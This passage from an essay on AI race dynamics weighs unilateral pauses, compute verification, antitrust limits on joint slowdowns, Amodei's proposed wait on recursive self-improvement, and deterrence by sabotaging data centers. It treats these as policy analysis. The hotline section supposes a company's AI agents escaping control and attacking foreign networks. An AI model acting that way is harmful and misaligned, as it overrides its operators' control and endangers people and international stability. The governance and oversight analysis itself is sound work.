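How far a failed pause sets a company back depends on which work it stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, with other research continuing, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. A company can lose a few days without much harm to see how its rivals react, but a delay that small gives them little to react to. Irving's pause would set the company back further and would be harder to dismiss.

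Alexander could answer that a company should promise to stop if the others do, which risks nothing. Irving doubts that companies would find this easier than stopping, because the promise would oblige them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. A rival might halt its large training runs but continue small experiments, or announce a halt but keep its data centers busy. A company that stops alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. But it would still have to judge ambiguous evidence later, when it decides whether enough others have followed. It could make that decision easier by publishing a date and a test before it stops.

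### Which numbers the writers dispute

The next table changes the invented figures in the direction that each argument points. None of the writers gave these numbers.

| Argument | Risk if the company races on | Risk if others follow | Risk if others race on | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 5% | 24% | 21% |
| Alexander: a lead buys a lot of safety | 15% | 5% | 24% | 47% |
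| CA23: there will be hardly any lead to spend | 23% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| Decker: it is too early for a pause to help much | 20% | 18% | 24% | 67% |
| Mowshowitz: a reasonable halt probably helps even if the race goes on | 20% | 5% | 19% | None |
| Pessimists: alignment is nearly hopeless in a race | 80% | 5% | 84% | 5% |
| Irving: the company can resume | 20% | 5% | 21% | 6% |

Alexander also disputes the value of p. He thinks some proposals for stopping alone would raise the chance of a global pause by an "infinitesimal" amount or not at all. If p is 1 percent, stopping is still the better choice only in Mowshowitz's row.

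*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tries to avoid relying on p. It argues that nobody can estimate the chance that a rival will cheat in secret, so a player should choose the option that minimizes its worst possible regret. The essay concludes that no rational actor could choose to pause, however dangerous superintelligence is, because a player who pauses may end up permanently subordinate to a rival that cheats, while one who cheats risks only a limited punishment. One reader replied that the winner may be the AI, and Grace makes the same reply to talk of an arms race.

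This reply can reverse the result. In the starting example, a company regrets 4 points of extra risk if it stops while others race, and 15 if it races when the others would have followed it in stopping. Under the same rule, it should therefore stop. It should race only if being beaten by a rival were as bad as more than 11 further points of risk.

These figures count only disasters, but a pause could also deprive the world of AI's benefits. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, warns that a pause would break the momentum of investment, and thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares this worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget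 about AI if it is so valuable. Her answer is convincing for a three-month halt by one company, but less so for a global pause lasting decades.

### If every company reasoned this way

Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C fails a moral test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence serves both sides equally well. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of this ideal, because any company can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore get ahead. If they all do, they all speed up, and none gains much of a lead to use for safety work.

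Irving's pause passes the test. If every company halts for three months and then extends the pause for as long as the others do, the race stops at once. A promise to stop only after others have stopped doesn't pass, because every company would wait for the others to stop first.

Alexander's answer to Buterin appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Like Buterin, he would prefer a bargain that benefits everyone, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if it can't get one. He considers war evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a militia is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stops the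 cartels has no reason to reward the militia.

Neither comparison quite fits. Unlike Ukraine's army, which doesn't risk destroying the world by winning, a careful AI company adds to the danger it fears. The government in Pace's comparison can stop both groups, but Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can. Buterin's test has a similar limit, because it identifies a policy that all companies should adopt but gives less guidance to a company whose rivals have already refused.

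### Taking part when abstaining changes nothing

Suppose the company in the starting example is certain that no other company would follow if it stopped. Stopping would then raise the risk from 20 to 24 percent, so anyone who judges acts only by their results would tell it to carry on. Many philosophers think that other things matter besides results.

Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined a chemist named George who badly needs work and could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will work faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this would require George to set aside the convictions his life is built on because of what another person would do. The objection explains why George might refuse, but his refusal would not protect the people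 whom the faster chemist's weapons may kill.

Other philosophers have focused on what people do together. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for harm they intentionally take part in, however little difference they make. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, where no single crew's bombs made much difference. On either view, an AI company can't excuse itself just by pointing out that its rivals would have built the same thing.

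But Parfit's gunmen do nothing for their victim, while the company in the example makes everyone a little safer by staying. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, examines a case closer to the company's. After the Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and their aid fed the killers too. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed longer. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

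This seems the right way to treat an AI company, and it supports Mowshowitz's view of who bears the burden of proof. A company that stays in the race needs good evidence that its presence lowers the risk, and it must actually use its lead for safety when the time comes. It has more to justify than the aid agencies did, because it is helping to create the danger and profiting from it.

The forecast of whether stopping would reduce risk is separate from the moral judgment about taking part. Someone may accept that a careful company lowers the risk and still refuse to work there, as George might. Someone else may see nothing wrong in taking part but want the company to stop because its rivals are likely to follow. Decker warns that treating work at an AI company as indecent will make companies dismiss warnings as a ploy. That is a reason to criticize them carefully, but it doesn't affect whether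 the work is wrong.

### Whether to resign

An employee deciding whether to quit faces the same questions on a smaller scale. The calculation differs between capabilities and alignment work, but the view that Alexander attacks implies that employees should quit either kind of job.

Suppose an alignment researcher lowers the risk of disaster by 0.02 percentage points more than her replacement would. Her public resignation would have a small chance of causing a general halt, which would lower the risk by 15 points. Resigning is better if that chance is above 0.02/15, or about 1 in 750. The chance could be lower for an unknown employee and higher for a famous one. If her managers ignore her work, her leaving does not raise the risk. A capabilities researcher who leaves slows the company down until it replaces him. By Alexander's reasoning, this wastes some of a careful company's lead, while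 in Gan's model a slower lab makes everyone safer.

Protest resignations have a more mixed record than Mowshowitz suggests in writing that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other contractors took over the work, much as the replaceability argument would predict.

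Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo later led the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's estimates of what a pause would delay and the scenario that Gan used. His departure therefore produced information that others could use, but it didn't stop OpenAI from racing. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly over safety, and their company became another competitor.

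Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before several chief executives endorsed a slowdown. Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face came at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the resignation contributed to those endorsements.

Employees have had the most power when they threatened to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. A threat to leave over safety would be harder to organize, because the OpenAI employees had another employer waiting and wanted their old boss back, not slower progress. Such a threat could work like a conditional contract, in which nobody has to resign unless enough colleagues sign. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not threaten to leave.

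## Laws, verification and agreements between states

Employees can legally threaten to resign together, but rival companies may break competition law if they agree to slow down AI development. Competition law deliberately keeps companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that sell the same product would all earn more if they all charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the rest. The law benefits customers by forbidding the firms from agreeing to keep prices high. An agreement to develop AI more slowly raises the same suspicion because it limits what the companies offer customers.

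### Agreements that the law may forbid

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. If a court accepts their reasoning, Irving's conditional pause could be legally risky too, because a company that invites its rivals to stop, and stays paused only if they do, comes close to proposing an agreement.

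*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI companies could cooperate, from testing one another's models to pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Joint testing is fairly easy to defend in an antitrust case, but a joint pause is much harder to defend because it restricts output. Felstead notes that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating, and in the United States private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

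Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. AI companies also sought a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

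Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, but several would welcome official guidance. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge their plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. One expert also cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defense.

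An exemption would only permit companies to cooperate. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. A law that slows all of them down avoids both problems, because companies that obey it haven't made an agreement with one another, and the government can punish those that don't obey.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for such a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

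1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
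5. Companies can't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this without human involvement. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

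Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might advance in steps too small to trigger it. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

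Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. He doesn't think the present science of risk assessment allows regulators to avoid disputed judgments about which models are too dangerous. A California bill, SB 27, would combine a computing limit with a waiting period from April 1, 2027. It would cover developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

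### Licensing without a published rule

The US government already has some control over AI model releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

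A company that loses permission to sell its model loses far more than one that breaks a voluntary promise. But a penalty improves incentives only if it falls mainly on companies that break the rules. In Ostrom's example of the two herders, fines that were only 70 percent accurate left both worse off than no fines at all. If the government keeps its criteria for approval secret, companies can't tell what they must do to win it, and the public can't check whether the government applies the criteria fairly. Control over releases also does little about a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

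According to The National Law Review, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. These include systems that screen job applicants. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. Neither set of rules limits the pace of development.

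The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Trump rejected calls for regulation in September. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Making companies pay for the harm

A developer that must pay for the harm its recklessness causes has reason to show restraint regardless of what its rivals do, and liability can make companies pay for more of that harm. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, so that a company that obeys the rules can still be liable for carelessness. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough by itself.

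One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion, so a purely selfish owner would spend no more than that to remove the risk.

Compulsory insurance could make up some of the difference. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers reduce harm only when their precautions outweigh this effect, and that they sometimes fail by underpricing risks to win business or by settling for box-checking.

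Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring developers to carry insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, one insurer owned jointly by the major developers would cover them all, and no developer could meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. With five equal owners, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's accident, so each would want the insurer to inspect the others. This could work for a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but not for one that bankrupts the insurer or kills everyone.

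### What inspectors could check

National laws may not delay superintelligence for long enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would require a slowdown of many years, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore favors pausing AI research quickly, partly to show China that the US is serious, then trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

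A joint slowdown needs verification, which is easier for AI than for biological weapons in one respect. The most capable models require large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity.

| What a country might hide | How others could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them at the factory and track their owners | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
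| Large data centers | Satellite images, power use and visits | Many small sites instead of one large one |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips, which inspectors compare with the finished model | Requires access to secret technology |
| Use of known computers for banned research | Logs of every job, with audits | False labels |
| New algorithms and small experiments | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | No reliable physical trace |

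The third method follows a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would later rerun parts of the training to check the developer's account.

Dean and Larsen (2026) address the fourth problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record how long each computing job ran, which chips it used, who ran it and for what purpose. Auditors would then calculate the share of the company's computing power used to make AI more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown reduces this share from 66 to 20 percent, and more of the computing power goes to serving customers.

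Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20 percent could be using 26, which is still far less than 66. The estimate covers computers the auditors know about, so it is little help in judging the risk of a hidden data center, which is the greater worry between states.

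Better algorithms also make hidden sites more dangerous over time. Suppose the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year. After three years, a hidden site could train a model that today needs a site eight times as large. An agreement would therefore have to tighten its limits or restrict research on algorithms, which is the hardest activity to observe.

Published models create a further gap, because once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate these models within the United States.

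### A hotline and the threat of sabotage

The United States and China have no agreement on the pace of AI. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit either country's AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company lost control of its agents and they attacked Chinese networks, China would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The call alone would prove little, because a government could make the same claim after a deliberate attack. Soviet officials, for example, lied for years about their biological weapons. But after a real accident, a government would want its rival to believe it, so it might allow some of its evidence to be checked.

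*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can restrain one another without an agreement. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. If the threat deters every state from racing, no state has to carry it out.

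The threat must be believable, however. In Abraham and colleagues' example with a shared cost of 10, each country expects a payoff of 60 if both hold back and 50 if both accelerate. Suppose one country accelerates, and sabotage would certainly return both to the slower pace. The other country would gain only 10 by choosing sabotage over accelerating too, so it would carry out its threat only if it expected to lose less than 10 from retaliation. With a shared cost of 40, each country expects only 20 if both accelerate, so sabotage is worthwhile if the expected loss from retaliation is less than 40. Countries that fear AI itself can therefore threaten sabotage more convincingly than countries that fear only losing the race.

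*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a bleaker result. In its one-round game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Both countries actually carry out sabotage in this game, whereas Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the fear of it will be enough.

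Repetition makes Root's game less stable, although it usually makes cooperation easier. An invented example with the robbers' payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose a player who defects has a probability h of crippling the other for good and getting 5 in every later round. Otherwise both get 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 and defecting is worth

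5 + 0.9(50h + 10(1 − h)) = 14 + 36h,

which is more than 30 when h is above 44 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is still only 49 percent. Patient players care more about future cooperation, but they also care more about a permanent victory. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first make matters worse too. Adding the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI can create conditions for cooperation, much as a larger shared cost does in Abraham and colleagues' model.

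Deterrence by sabotage also faces practical objections. Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack, and a country might not notice a breakthrough in algorithms until it is too late. Destroying a data center might only delay a project whose researchers and code survive. A country that expects an attack also has reason to hide its computers, which makes any later agreement harder to verify. A strike on another nuclear power's data centers could start the kind of war deterrence is supposed to prevent.

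Others at RAND have proposed less aggressive policies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would prepare the United States to withstand whatever its rivals develop, without any limit on the pace of AI. Resilience makes losing a race less harmful, so a country can hold back with less trust in its rivals. Resilience offers much less protection from an AI that nobody controls.

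### Could developers and states govern themselves?

Ostrom's communities managed without an outside ruler when certain conditions held. AI developers and states meet some of them.

| Condition | Frontier developers in the United States | States |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Holds | Holds for now, since the United States and China lead |
| Clear boundaries | Holds in part: spending identifies the largest developers, but published models help newcomers | Fails: chips, stolen models and published weights cross borders |
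| Visible violations | Could hold for large training runs if auditors have access | Holds in part for large data centers, but fails for hidden sites and research |
| Graduated penalties | Fails so far, though a regulator could start with fines and go on to block training | Fails: no agreed steps lie between a protest and sabotage |

The developers are closer to meeting these conditions, and a government could supply most of what they lack. The United States and China have no government above them, but they could agree on penalties in advance, starting with extra inspections and then limits on chip sales. Those limits would hurt a country only if it still depended on imported chips, and export controls give China a reason to make its own. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties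 of the Cold War.

### What a slowdown could cost

The charge of "moat-digging", that rules shield incumbents from competition, is strongest against rules with high fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will spend 0.1% of it on compliance, but a start-up with $100 million will spend half. A speed limit that applies only to the largest developers has the opposite effect, because it lets smaller rivals catch up. Unless the limit also covers those rivals once they reach the frontier, it will only change who leads.

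Countries outside an agreement could gain in the same way. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This should reduce China's gain, but Chinese companies also do their own research, so it can't justify a long American slowdown by itself.

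A government that can stop a company's training can also use that power to reward its friends. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, J. Benton Heath (2026) criticizes the June executive order for relying on broad presidential discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models. Published criteria and court appeals would help, but they would not restrain a government that exempted its own military projects. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could even leave the two governments in control of the most powerful systems, with each open to inspection only by the other.

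If AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. In his September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a two-month delay would lead to about a million more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.0125-percentage-point risk of extinction. A thirty-year delay would lead to 180 million more deaths, equal to a 2.25-point risk. These estimates exclude future generations and every benefit except longer lives. They suggest that a short delay is justified even if it reduces the risk of extinction only slightly, while a pause lasting decades needs much better evidence.

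### Who should set the pace

People disagree about how to weigh such losses, and technical expertise doesn't settle the matter. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in September 2026 that a citizens' assembly, made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, should set the pace of AI. Members of such an assembly hear from experts and from one another before they decide.

The models of AI races give some support to this idea, since executives who expect to gain enormously from being first have more reason to race than their customers do. People chosen by lot would mostly share the customers' payoffs, and they wouldn't need campaign donations or have to win the next election.

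Citizens' assemblies have influenced difficult decisions before. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalizing the country's abortion law, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months drafting climate proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or rejected many of them. An assembly on AI would need a firmer promise that the government would act on its decisions.

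Nine months is also a long time in AI development. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would justify going faster, while an agency applied those decisions to particular models. The assembly would have no authority over China, whose government would have to accept the same limits for its own reasons.
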